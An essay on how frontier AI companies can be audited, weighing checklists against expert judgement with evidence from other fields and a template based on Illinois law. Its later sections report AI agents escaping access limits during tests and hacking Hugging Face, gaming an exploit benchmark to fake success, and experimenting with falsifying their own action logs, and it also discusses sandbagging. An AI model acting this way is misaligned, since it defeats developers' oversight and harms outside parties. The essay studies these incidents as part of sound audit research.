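# Checklists and Expert Audits of Frontier AI Companies: What Each Detects and Who Should Audit

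## What an audit of a frontier AI company examines, and two ways to do it

An audit of a frontier AI company examines the company's safety claims, systems and practices against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. Frontier AI companies, also called frontier AI developers, build general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to models no more than a year behind the state of the art, and counts as a developer any company that trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends what one can do. A company that only builds a customer-service tool on someone else's model does not qualify. The paper is a proposal, and several of its nearly fifty authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so its case for more auditing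 comes partly from interested parties, though its vocabulary is still useful.

An auditor can mark each requirement on a pre-written list as met or not met. Alternatively, specialists can examine the company's systems, records and people and form their own judgement.

The choice between a checklist and an expert audit has become a practical one in late 2026. Illinois will require annual independent audits from January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In November, OpenAI named four organisations whose staff will work inside the company as assessors. These auditors and assessors have no agreed standards to check against.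 OpenAI conceded that none exist for embedded assessments, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A California law asks working groups to write standards for auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan their own standards body, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Until one of these groups finishes its standards, whoever commissions an audit will have to devise the criteria, and a checklist is the quickest kind to write.

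### What there is to examine

An audit of a frontier AI company examines much more than its models. Brundage and colleagues divide the subject into models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Most outside scrutiny has covered only the models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that third-party evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, without access to the developer's live internal systems.

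An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. People use it as part of a system that also includes filters that screen its inputs and outputs, the standing instructions it runs under, and the tools it can operate. A developer runs many such systems at once, including research versions that nobody outside the company sees and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the flagship system may find no problems in it and learn nothing about the others.

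For hardware, the auditor checks how many chips the company has, who can access them and what they are running. Records of computing time can expose a large training run that the company never announced. If the records don't add up, the company may be hiding something or may have lost track of its own activities. Information security matters in every part of the audit. A developer can secure the interface its customers use but store the model's weights carelessly, and a thief who takes the weights can run the model with none of the filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier companies.

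Governance means who makes decisions and on what evidence. An auditor asks who can stop a release, what they read before letting it go ahead, who wrote that material, and what the writer stood to gain. The answers also help the auditor decide how far to trust everything else in the file.

The Hugging Face incident shows why the wider scope matters. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI models got round limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues attribute such incidents to weaknesses in how developers monitor and contain their own AI agents. No test of a public chatbot would have examined those weaknesses. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an older piece by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, also describes auditors examining the design of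 a training run before it starts, to reduce the chance that a dangerous model is created.

Auditors are better prepared for some parts of an audit than for others. Security specialists have long tested computer networks by trying to break into them, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, treats extending these tests to AI infrastructure as fairly straightforward. It predicts more difficulty with a more central task, which is checking whether a model's internal behaviour conforms to the safety properties its developer states.

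The auditor also needs a standard to measure all this against. Many developers publish a frontier safety framework, which describes how the company assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual process. Staff test whether a new model crosses a capability threshold, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon. If it does, they add safeguards and then assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They may set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case contains a claim, the test results behind it, the assumptions, and the conditions under which the claim holds, and a reviewer can challenge any of these. The Forum's example of a claim is that "this model cannot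 meaningfully assist with biological weapons development".

Frameworks make awkward audit criteria, though, because some of their commitments are so loose that a company could hardly fail to meet them. Charnock and colleagues collect several frameworks' commitments on outside testing. Anthropic's provides for it "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply the law and industry best practice as well, because confirming a trivial claim has little value.

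### Evaluations, red teams, certificates and self-assessment

A model evaluation measures something about a model, such as how many of a hundred hacking problems it solves. Even if the result is sound, it doesn't show whether anyone at the company read it before launch.

In a red-team exercise, specialists attack a system the way an adversary would and report which attacks succeeded. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is good evidence about one safeguard, but outsiders can learn very little from it about how Anthropic decides to release a model.

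In a self-assessment, a company's own staff examine its systems. They know the systems best and have access that outsiders lack, but they work for people who want to release the product. The "system card" that a developer publishes with a new model is largely self-assessment, though it sometimes includes outside results.

Certification is a declaration by some body that a product or an organisation meets a standard. The certificate normally rests on an audit or a test, but it reduces the findings to a pass. That works well enough for a simple product such as a kettle, but an AI system changes all the time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so they propose that certificates lapse when the assumptions behind them stop holding. An audit can also end in a list of faults instead of a certificate.

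An auditor may use evaluations and red-teaming as tools, but an audit also needs criteria and a conclusion about the company's claims or practices. Some of what the news calls auditing is narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work planned for OpenAI's November programme. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will help debug models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. All of this work could contribute to an audit, but according to ITPro's description, none of the four firms is responsible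 for judging the company as a whole.

### The checklist audit and the expert audit

In a checklist audit, the auditor marks each item on a fixed list as met or not met and has little freedom to look beyond the list. The list is usually a template, a pre-written form that the company or its auditor fills in. In an expert audit, specialists choose the tests, follow leads and judge whether a safeguard is adequate.

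Most real audits will fall somewhere between these two approaches. Specialists also use lists, if only to avoid forgetting things, and even an auditor who strictly follows a checklist must sometimes judge whether a two-page memo counts as a "documented procedure". A fair way to place an audit between the two is to ask whether the checklist's author decided in advance what the auditor examines next, or the auditor decides during the audit.

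A fixed list is cheap, and two auditors who use it should reach similar answers, which lets readers compare companies. Specialists cost more and may disagree with each other, but they can notice problems that nobody thought to put on the list. Brundage and colleagues take a middle position. They want a standard process in which auditors choose their own methods and change the scope as issues come up, and they warn against audits becoming a "checkbox exercise".

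### One requirement, both ways

Almost any list of requirements would include "the company tests models for dangerous capabilities before release". Dangerous capabilities include helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks.

The template has a row for the requirement, with a box for "met" or "not met", a space for the supporting document and perhaps a date. Someone at the company attaches the test report for its newest model. The auditor checks that the report is dated before the launch and ticks "met". The answer is true, and the check may have taken ten minutes.

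A specialist would probably first ask which model the company tested. Developers save many versions during training, and the one in the report may differ from the one that customers got, so the specialist requests the identifiers of both. The specialist also asks whether the safeguards were on during testing. A model with the usual training to refuse harmful requests can score badly on a biology test because it declines to answer, so the specialist needs a version with minimal safeguards to measure the model's knowledge fairly.

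The specialist next examines the test itself. A reviewer should raise doubts like those Frontier Model Forum describes. Questions about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, and hacking exercises may measure skill at puzzles. A test can also be so easy that it gives no warning, or so hard that a dangerous model fails it. To settle such doubts, the specialist asks for the exact prompts, the scoring rules, the logs of the model's answers and the company's threshold, and asks whether the company set that threshold before or after seeing the scores.

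Then the specialist re-runs some of the company's tests. Repeating all of them is rarely practical, so it makes sense to choose those with surprising results or results close to a threshold, such as a score just short of the level the company considers dangerous. The Forum notes that replication often reveals errors in how the original team ran a test, or shows that small changes in wording shift the score. But a different score on the second run doesn't prove that the first was wrong, because models don't give the same answer every time and an outsider may not get an identical version to test. A specialist would also look for sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could.

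The last part of the audit has little to do with the model. The specialist reads the release checklist and the record of the decision, and interviews the people who took part. The specialist tries to establish who saw the results and when, whether a bad result could have delayed the launch, and what counts as "release" if the company's own staff had been using the model for weeks beforehand.

A company can truthfully mark a checklist item for outside testing before release as "met" even if the testers had less time than agreed. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that this happened to SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work. According to the article, AEF-1, a voluntary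 standard among evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

### What the auditor can claim afterwards

Auditors of financial controls ask whether a safeguard exists, whether it would work if people followed it (design effectiveness), and whether people follow it and it works (operating effectiveness). In the example, the form showed that a testing procedure exists and that staff used it at least once. The specialist's questions about pathogens and puzzles concern design, while those about which version the team tested and who read the results concern operation.

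A safeguard can fail on one count and pass on another. A team may run a useless test for every release, or have a good test but skip it when a launch is late. A checklist can partly check operation, for instance by requiring evidence from the last five releases. Design is harder to check this way because someone has to judge whether the test would catch a dangerous model, and there is no accepted pass mark. A failure on any of the three counts is a safety gap if it matters to the risk being examined.

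Audits also differ in how sure the auditor is of the conclusion. In accounting, an auditor giving limited assurance typically writes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a problem. Reasonable assurance requires more work and is stated as a positive opinion. Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to four AI Assurance Levels. Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, though they note that the public tends to treat financial audits as one.

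An audit's detection rate is the share of existing safety gaps that it finds, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound safeguards that it wrongly reports as gaps. Suppose 10 of a company's 50 safeguards are defective. One auditor reports 6 problems, 5 of them real, for a detection rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent (1 of the 40 sound safeguards). Another reports 21 problems, 9 of them real, for a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent (12 of 40). Which audit is better depends on how much harm a missed gap would do compared with the weeks engineers would lose on problems that aren't there. If the gap is in a filter against weapons advice, most people would accept the false alarms.

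Calculating an audit's detection rate requires knowing how many gaps there were to find, and in a real company nobody knows that. In three weeks at Anthropic, METR found several vulnerabilities that the company's own checks had missed, but nobody knows how many METR missed. The surest way to know the total is to plant the gaps before the audit.

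## What experiments in other fields show about checklists and expertise

Nobody appears to have directly compared checklist audits with audits based on expert judgement at an AI company. A search of research preprints posted since 2025 found no study in which one team audited an AI developer from a checklist, a second team used its own judgement, and researchers counted the gaps each team found. The search was narrow, and a company may have run such a test privately. Anyone commissioning an audit today probably has to choose a method without that evidence.

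The nearest thing to a measurement is Brundage and colleagues' list of what they expect audits at their various assurance levels to detect. At the lower levels, they expect an audit to catch negligence, basic security failures, and a company that shows the auditor only its favourable test results. At AAL-3, auditors directly verify every material part of the company's safety cases and keep monitoring the company for years. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at that level to catch most deliberate concealment too, and even a large undisclosed training run, provided that someone keeps proper records of the company's computing. These expectations are plausible, but nobody has tested them. The levels also differ in how much access and time auditors get, so comparing their results wouldn't isolate the effect of letting specialists use their judgement.

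The evidence therefore has to come from people such as accountants, programmers and interface designers, whose work is easier to turn into an experiment. A researcher can hand them the accounts of a company already known to be fraudulent, or a document with 42 known faults, and see how much they notice. (The best-known field experiment on working auditors, at factories in Gujarat, changed who chose and paid the auditors rather than how they looked for problems.)

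### Surgery and prediction

Checklists owe much of their reputation to surgery. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths and complications fell after hospitals in eight cities around the world adopted a short checklist from the World Health Organization. Surgical teams using it stop at set points to confirm, for example, that they have the right patient and are about to cut in the right place. The surgeons already knew all of these steps. The checklist most likely helped because busy teams forget things, though the pauses may also have made people in the room talk to each other.

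Haynes and colleagues compared the same hospitals before and after, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues studied the adoption of surgical checklists by hospitals across Ontario and found no significant fall in deaths or complications. Perhaps Ontario's hospitals were already careful, or perhaps the benefit was always smaller than it first looked. Staff ordered to complete a form may also have completed it and changed little else, which should worry anyone planning a compulsory template for AI companies. The two studies don't show which explanation is right.

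In both studies, the people who completed the checklist were performing the operation themselves. The equivalent at an AI company is a launch checklist for engineers, with items such as turning on the output filters and confirming that the model about to ship is the one the company tested. The surgical results are some evidence that such a list would help, but much weaker evidence that a checklist would help an auditor determine months later whether the filters work.

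Fixed rules also have a good record in prediction. In 2000 Grove and colleagues pooled studies that compared clinicians' judgments with formulas that combined information about a person by a fixed rule. The formulas usually did at least as well as the clinicians and often did better. Probation services have also moved toward statistical prediction. Harris, of the University of Texas at San Antonio, writes that statistical tools for assessing offenders' risk have been available for over 25 years and that relying on them has become a fundamental principle of the field.

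Unlike people, a formula treats the same facts the same way every time. But somebody has to work out how much weight to give each fact, using many past cases with known outcomes. A probation service has thousands of these cases, while frontier AI has a handful of companies and a short history of incidents. Nobody can yet calculate, therefore, how much a missing incident log should count against a good result on a hacking test.

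The evidence from surgery and prediction suggests what lists are good for. A list helps people remember steps they already know, and a rule with fixed weights helps them treat known facts consistently. Neither should help much in finding a problem that nobody thought to list, and a list could do harm if it takes attention away from looking for such problems. An audit requires both remembering, such as asking for a missing test report, and finding, such as noticing that a biology test measures the wrong skill. If this explanation is right, checklists should do worst on tasks that are mostly about finding unlisted problems.

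### Auditors looking for fraud

To detect fraud, auditors mostly have to find what the managers responsible are hiding, and those managers may well know what the auditor's checklist contains. Auditors have long used lists of warning signs, called "red flags". In a 1989 experiment by Karen Pincus, a red-flags questionnaire helped auditors remember warning signs, and those who used it considered a fuller and more uniform set than those who did not. But when the company in the case was fraudulent, the auditors without the questionnaire judged the risk better.

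Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken action over fraud. The auditors rated the risk of fraud and then designed an audit programme, the set of procedures they would carry out. Some had a standard risk checklist. Separately, some had a standard audit programme to start from. Asare and Wright scored the plans against a benchmark validated by a panel of experts.

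Auditors with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than auditors without it. Those who started from the standard programme designed a less effective one, and they were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist. Auditors who rated the risk higher didn't plan better procedures, but they were more inclined to bring in specialists. So if a checklist makes an auditor less worried, it could also make the auditor less likely to call in a specialist when the case needs one.

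The auditors saw only a fraudulent company, so a lower rating always counted as a worse one. With an honest company, the lower rating would have been correct. The experiment therefore can't show whether the checklist made auditors worse at distinguishing fraud from honesty or just less suspicious in general. The difference matters when auditing an AI company, because a less suspicious auditor would at least raise fewer false alarms.

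The dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken the influence of relevant ones, is one reason an auditor with a checklist might become less wary. In *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, Wood had senior auditors assess the risk of fraud, some with a decision aid and some without. When the case included irrelevant information, the auditors with the aid lowered their assessments more than the others did.

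Wood's result seems to conflict with the idea that lists help people weigh facts consistently. The difference is probably in who does the weighing. A formula can give an irrelevant fact a weight of zero, whereas an auditor with a list of unweighted items still has to weigh them mentally, after reading a page of rows that all look equally important. If a template for an AI company had 39 reassuring answers and one revealing that any engineer can switch off the monitoring of the company's AI agents, someone who read it from top to bottom might feel mostly reassured. Nobody has tested this at an AI company, though the experiment would be easy to run.

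Written prompts can help auditors identify fraud. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, a dissertation on fraud risk, reports an experiment in which prompts told some auditors to link the red flags explicitly to what the client's managers were trying to achieve. Those auditors identified more of the likely frauds. The prompt was as fixed as any checklist item, but to answer it the auditors had to work out how somebody might cheat. An auditor of an AI company could ask what a team stood to gain from a low score on a dangerous-capability test, and how it could have got one.

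The fraud studies apply best to gaps that someone at the company would rather the auditor didn't find. Many gaps will be oversights that nobody is hiding, and for those the memory benefit that Pincus found may matter more, since the auditor only has to remember to ask.

### Programmers looking for faults

Software researchers have run the most direct tests of checklists against unaided reading. In a software inspection, several people look for faults in a document, often a specification of what a program must do, before anyone builds the program. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared three ways of reading with 48 graduate students. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications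 company.

The participants worked in teams of three on two specifications. One, for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator, was 24 pages long and had 42 known faults. The other, for a car's cruise control, was 31 pages long and had 26. All the faults were either in the original documents or introduced by accident when the researchers adapted them. Each person read alone for up to two hours, and then the team met to agree on a list of faults.

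Every reviewer received a classification of the types of fault that can occur, such as missing functions and inconsistent information. Some teams had nothing else to go on. Other teams also had a checklist of detailed questions taken from several industrial checklists. In the remaining teams, each member followed a "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. The researchers wrote the scenarios by turning checklist items into procedures. The teams found the following average shares of the known faults:

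| Method | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control | Students, water level | Students, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 24% | 27% | 43% | 31% |
| Checklist | 17% | 15% | 41% | 24% |
| Scenarios | 43% | 33% | 57% | 45% |

The checklist made no reliable difference for the students, but the professionals did significantly worse with it than without it. Each of the professionals' four checklist inspections found at most 19 percent of the faults, while each of their four inspections without a checklist found at least 19 percent. Four inspections per method is a small number, so I wouldn't base a policy on this result alone.

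Surprisingly, the professionals also found fewer faults than the students, whichever method they used. The specifications used a formal notation that wasn't standard in industry, so years of ordinary programming may not have helped much.

Teams that used the scenarios found the most faults, even though Porter and Votta estimate that the scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. The scenarios were written instructions too, so this result complicates the idea that lists are bad for finding things. Porter and Votta blame the checklist's generality. A question such as whether the document defines all its interfaces clearly doesn't tell readers how to check, and readers who all have the same long list duplicate each other's work and leave the same parts unexamined.

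An AI audit template can have the same weakness. "The company tests models for dangerous capabilities" is a general item. Under a specific procedure, one named auditor would compare the identifiers of the model tested and the model shipped for each of the last five releases, and report any mismatch. That auditor would probably find more mismatches than three people who each had the general item among fifty others, but the procedure would be useless for finding any other kind of gap.

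Later experiments have given scenarios less support. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, reused the original materials and found no evidence that scenarios worked better. They reported difficulties in using the materials with people of a different culture and different skills. Ciolkowski pooled experiments on a related method, perspective-based reading, in which each reviewer reads as a particular user of the document, such as a tester. According to *What do we know about perspective based reading* (2009), teams using this method on requirements documents did better than teams with no method but worse than teams using checklists. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias in the experiments. Madeyski and Kitchenham later corrected and re-analysed the data, according to R Documentation's *Ciolkowski09ESEM.MetaAnalysis.PBRvsCBRorAR*,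 so the pooled figures are not final.

These results suggest that a checklist has no dependable advantage over careful reading, and that its effect varies with the list and the reader. They are too mixed to show that checklists generally make reviewers worse.

The finding about team meetings has held up better. Among the professionals, meetings found 5.0 percent of the faults for the first time but lost 6.7 percent that an individual had already found. The net loss was too small to distinguish from zero. Fusaro and colleagues also found that meetings brought no improvement. Porter and Votta suggest that meetings lose faults because colleagues talk a reviewer out of a real fault or because the reviewer can't reconstruct it in the meeting. An audit team can guard against this by keeping each member's own notes and explaining in writing why it dropped a finding.

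These experiments are a fair model for one part of an AI audit, reading a company's documents. But the readers had two hours with a complete document of modest length, while an auditor may have thousands of pages and no way of knowing what the company left out. The experiments also compared methods rather than levels of expertise, so they can't show what a specialist would have added.

### The same method in different hands

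Jakob Nielsen, a user-interface researcher, directly tested the effect of expertise. He had helped develop heuristic evaluation, in which people judge an interface against a short list of principles, such as "speak the user's language" and "prevent errors". *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) had earlier reported four experiments in which one person working alone noticed only 20 to 51 percent of the problems.

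For *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (1992), Nielsen gave three groups the same eleven-line printed dialogue between a customer and a bank's automated telephone system. The customer keys in everything needed to move $1,000 between two accounts, and only then learns that the function isn't available to them. The dialogue contains 16 usability problems. The groups were computer science students with no training in interface design, usability specialists, and usability specialists who also knew telephone systems, whom Nielsen calls double specialists.

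| Evaluators | Number | Found by one person, on average | Found by a small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 31 | 22% | 51% (five people) |
| Usability specialists | 19 | 41% | 74–87% (three to five people) |
| Double specialists | 14 | 60% | 81–90% (two to three people) |

Nielsen calculated the last column by forming random groups and counting a problem as found if any member had found it. A group needed fourteen students to find more than 75 percent of the problems, but only two double specialists. A company that wants to save money by sending more junior auditors with a good template should consider that comparison carefully.

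Of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing how well untrained people do with a template, but Nielsen doesn't say explicitly that every student had the list of principles to hand. No group worked without the method, so the experiment measures the effect of expertise but not of the list. The percentages are also somewhat too high, because the 16 problems are only those that somebody noticed.

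More than half of the students spotted each of the three most serious problems, including the error message that came too late. Many of the problems they missed were specific to telephones. For example, the system's menu gave each number before its meaning ("Enter one for account information"), so callers had to remember a number before they knew what it was for. This would hardly matter on a screen. The problem was noticed by 71 percent of the double specialists, 11 percent of the ordinary specialists and 3 percent of the students.

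Nielsen classifies that problem under the principle of minimising the user's memory load, which was on the list. The difference between listed and unlisted problems is therefore less clear here than it seemed in surgery. "Confirm the patient's identity" tells a nurse what to do, but a general principle can cover a problem without helping anyone to see it. Even Nielsen left six of the 16 problems off his own first list of problems and added them after reading what the other evaluators found.

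The item "dangerous-capability tests are adequate" would work the same way in an AI audit. A biology test that measures the wrong skill should fail this item, but an auditor who knows no biology could read the test and mark it adequate. General expertise in auditing or computer security might not be enough either. An experienced security tester who has never worked with language models is in much the same position as Nielsen's ordinary specialists, who knew interfaces well but not telephones.

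The comparison may overstate how well untrained auditors would do. A serious usability problem confuses users, and anybody can imagine being a user. A serious safety gap may have no visible effect until someone attacks the system, so there is less reason to expect beginners to find the worst ones. But the comparison may also overstate the specialists' advantage, because Nielsen gives no count of complaints that turned out to be wrong, and specialists might well raise more false alarms than students.

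Nielsen also examined which kinds of problems are hard to find, using 211 problems from six interfaces. Some were missing elements, things the designers should have included but hadn't. For example, the telephone system's final error message gave no advice on what to do next, and only 21 percent of the double specialists noticed. When evaluators worked from paper, one person found about 33 percent of the missing elements and about half of the other problems. With a running system, one person found 30 percent of the missing elements and about 25 percent of the other problems, a slight reversal. The two conditions involved different interfaces, which may have affected the results, but Nielsen's explanation is persuasive. Someone using a running system gets stuck when they need the missing element, while someone reading on paper turns to the next page.

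Many important gaps at an AI company are also missing elements. For example, nobody may have set up an alarm or authorised anyone to stop a training run. Such gaps are unlikely to appear in the company's documents, so an auditor has a better chance of finding them by asking staff to trigger the alarm or pause a run and watching where they get stuck.

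## Testing a template: what a row of "yes" answers leaves unknown

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects that a large developer must cover in its frontier safety framework from January 1, 2028. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Anyone could make an audit template from this list by turning each subject into a yes/no question for the company. The Act doesn't prescribe such a template, and the annual audits it requires go further than a yes/no form would.

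Suppose a company truthfully answered "yes" to every question in the template. The table covers nine of the ten subjects. It leaves out the use of national and international standards because there are still few to use.

| Question | What "yes" establishes | What "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds:** Has the company defined thresholds for dangerous capabilities and a way to assess them? | Written thresholds and a testing method exist | Whether the thresholds give enough warning, and whether the tests measure the right ability |
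| **Mitigations:** Does it apply safeguards based on the results? | Some safeguards follow from some tests | How many attacks they stop, and which systems run without them |
| **Deployment review:** Does it review the assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house? | A review takes place | Whether the reviewers can refuse, and how much use counts as "extensive" |
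| **Third-party evaluation:** Do outsiders assess the risks and safeguards? | At least one outsider did some work | Which model they saw, for how long, and with what access |
| **Updates:** Does it revisit the framework and have criteria for changing it? | The framework has a recent revision date | Whether the revision made the commitments stronger or weaker |
| **Model weights:** Does it protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer? | Security measures exist | Whether a skilled intruder or an employee could get round them |
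| **Incident response:** Can it identify and respond to critical safety incidents? | There is a plan and someone to call | Whether staff would recognise an incident, and who can stop a model that is running |
| **Governance:** Do internal practices make sure all this happens? | Named people are responsible | Whether they have the authority, time and information to do it |
| **Internal use:** Does it assess and manage the risks of using its own models, including a model getting round oversight? | Somebody has assessed some internal use | Whether the assessment covers research models, training runs and tests |

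The wording of a question affects what evidence an auditor needs to answer it. The Act requires a company to describe in its framework how it "approaches" each subject, and to implement and comply with that framework. An auditor can answer "does the framework describe safeguards?" by reading one document. The questions in the table concern what the company does, so a careful auditor would want evidence for each answer. Even with that evidence, the auditor would know little about the matters in the right-hand column.

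Sometimes a reader would learn more from the company's website than from the form. A company that weakens its framework can truthfully answer "yes" to the question about updates. But the Act requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and anyone who compares the two versions can see what the company removed.

### How a true answer can mislead

Some "yes" answers describe a procedure that staff don't follow. Suppose a framework calls for a safety review before extensive internal use of a new model. The company produces minutes of the review, but they date from the sixth week after training ended, and engineers had been using the model every day since the first week. A checklist can catch this fairly easily if it has spaces for the date of the review and the date extensive use began, instead of a single "yes" box. Such gaps usually leave records, and comparing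 records doesn't take much expertise.

A safeguard can also run as intended and still be too weak. A filter might block 95 percent of requests for help with a weapon. The company has the filter and has switched it on, and the test report supports the 95 percent figure. But if each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tries 50 times has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Whether the filter is good enough depends on whether the company notices repeated attempts and closes the account, which is a separate safeguard and possibly another team's job.

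A test may also fail to measure what the company thinks it measures. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an example from ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. During OpenAI's tests in July, AI agents worked out how to produce the right string without breaking in. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted that string. A high score could therefore have come from cheating rather than from skill at hacking.

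Low scores on the same test are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and METR reports that some tasks were impossible. If all 198 were impossible, a perfect model that didn't cheat would score 78 percent. A company that had set its danger threshold at 80 percent could test every model, truthfully answer "yes" to the question about thresholds, and never receive a warning.

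A form can miss a serious event because its definitions exclude it. The Illinois General Assembly defined "critical safety incident" in four ways, three of which require actual harm. Two involve death or injury, either after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights or after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports anything on that scale from the July attack on Hugging Face.

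The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. METR found that agents had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents' behaviour meets the definition. A company with an excellent procedure for critical safety incidents could therefore decide that it doesn't apply when its AI agents hack another company.

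The definition of "deploy" causes a similar problem. The Act defines it as making a model available to a third party, so a company doesn't deploy a model that it keeps for its own research. The Act deals with such models through its provisions on internal use but doesn't define "internal use". A company might take the term to mean employees using a model for their work, and leave out a model that employees are only testing.

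Anyone who reads the definitions can see an exclusion of this kind, but a hazard that nobody thought of doesn't appear on the form at all. Before 2026, a template's author would probably have asked whether a single model could escape from its test environment. Asking whether hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately could find each other and divide up the work would have taken more imagination. The Act's wording about a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" is broad enough to cover this, but someone completing the form would still have to think of it. Nielsen's principle about memory load likewise covered the telephone menu that most of his evaluators missed.

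### Four ways to mistake a part for the whole

Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" to mean a wrong conclusion about a company drawn from one part of it, or from a simplified picture of it. The conclusion can be wrong even if the finding about the part is correct. They warn that it is easy to audit whatever is most legible instead of whatever carries the most risk. A template makes this more tempting because the person completing it has to attach a document to each row and will naturally choose a tidy one.

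They describe four such errors. One is portfolio blindness, which means judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. For example, an outside firm tests the flagship chatbot and finds it well controlled, so the company answers "yes" to the question about third-party evaluation. But a large customer is using a version that refuses fewer requests, and nobody outside the company has examined that version.

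With configuration drift, the audit's conclusion was right about the system on the day of the audit, or in a test environment, but the deployed system is different. Suppose an auditor approves a model in March, and in April the company lets it browse the web and loosens one of its filters. The model can now do things the auditor never tested, but its weights are identical, so a form that identifies it only by name and version still looks current.

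Brundage and colleagues also warn about non-compositional safety, where parts that are safe on their own make an unsafe whole. A model might refuse to plan a cyberattack but answer ten harmless-looking questions, each in a separate chat, and the answers might together amount to a plan. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls, so an auditor who fails the company because of the model alone could be raising a false alarm.

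Boundary mismatch occurs when an auditor examines the security of the product and misses weaker security in the company's internal systems. A company may check its customers' identities, limit their requests and watch for abuse, while a contractor's forgotten account gives access to the research network. The template's question about model weights would lead an auditor to part of that network, but not to the internal code or experiment records, which an intruder could also steal or alter.

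To guard against these errors, Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the assumptions under which the part examined represents the whole company. A template could have a column for those assumptions, but only someone who understands how the company's systems interact could fill it in properly.

### Two existing forms

The nine questions are a crude template, and judging every standard form by them would be unfair. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is more demanding. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its development or use of AI. An annex lists 38 controls in areas such as impact assessment, data, the AI system life cycle, and relations with suppliers and customers. The organisation decides which controls it needs and must justify leaving any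 out. Auditors from a certification body then look for evidence that the management system operates, usually by sampling records and interviewing staff.

An audit like that can find that nobody is responsible for AI risk, that staff have no way to report concerns, or that a procedure exists only on paper. These faults are common and serious, and a company that fixed them would probably become safer. But the standard is for organisations of every kind, so the same controls must suit a hospital that buys scheduling software and a company that trains frontier models. The standard sets no limit on how much a model may help with a biological weapon, and no minimum strength for the barriers around a hacking test. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001. Its models' break-ins during tests in 2026 don't show that the certificate was mistaken, because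 the certification didn't assess those tests.

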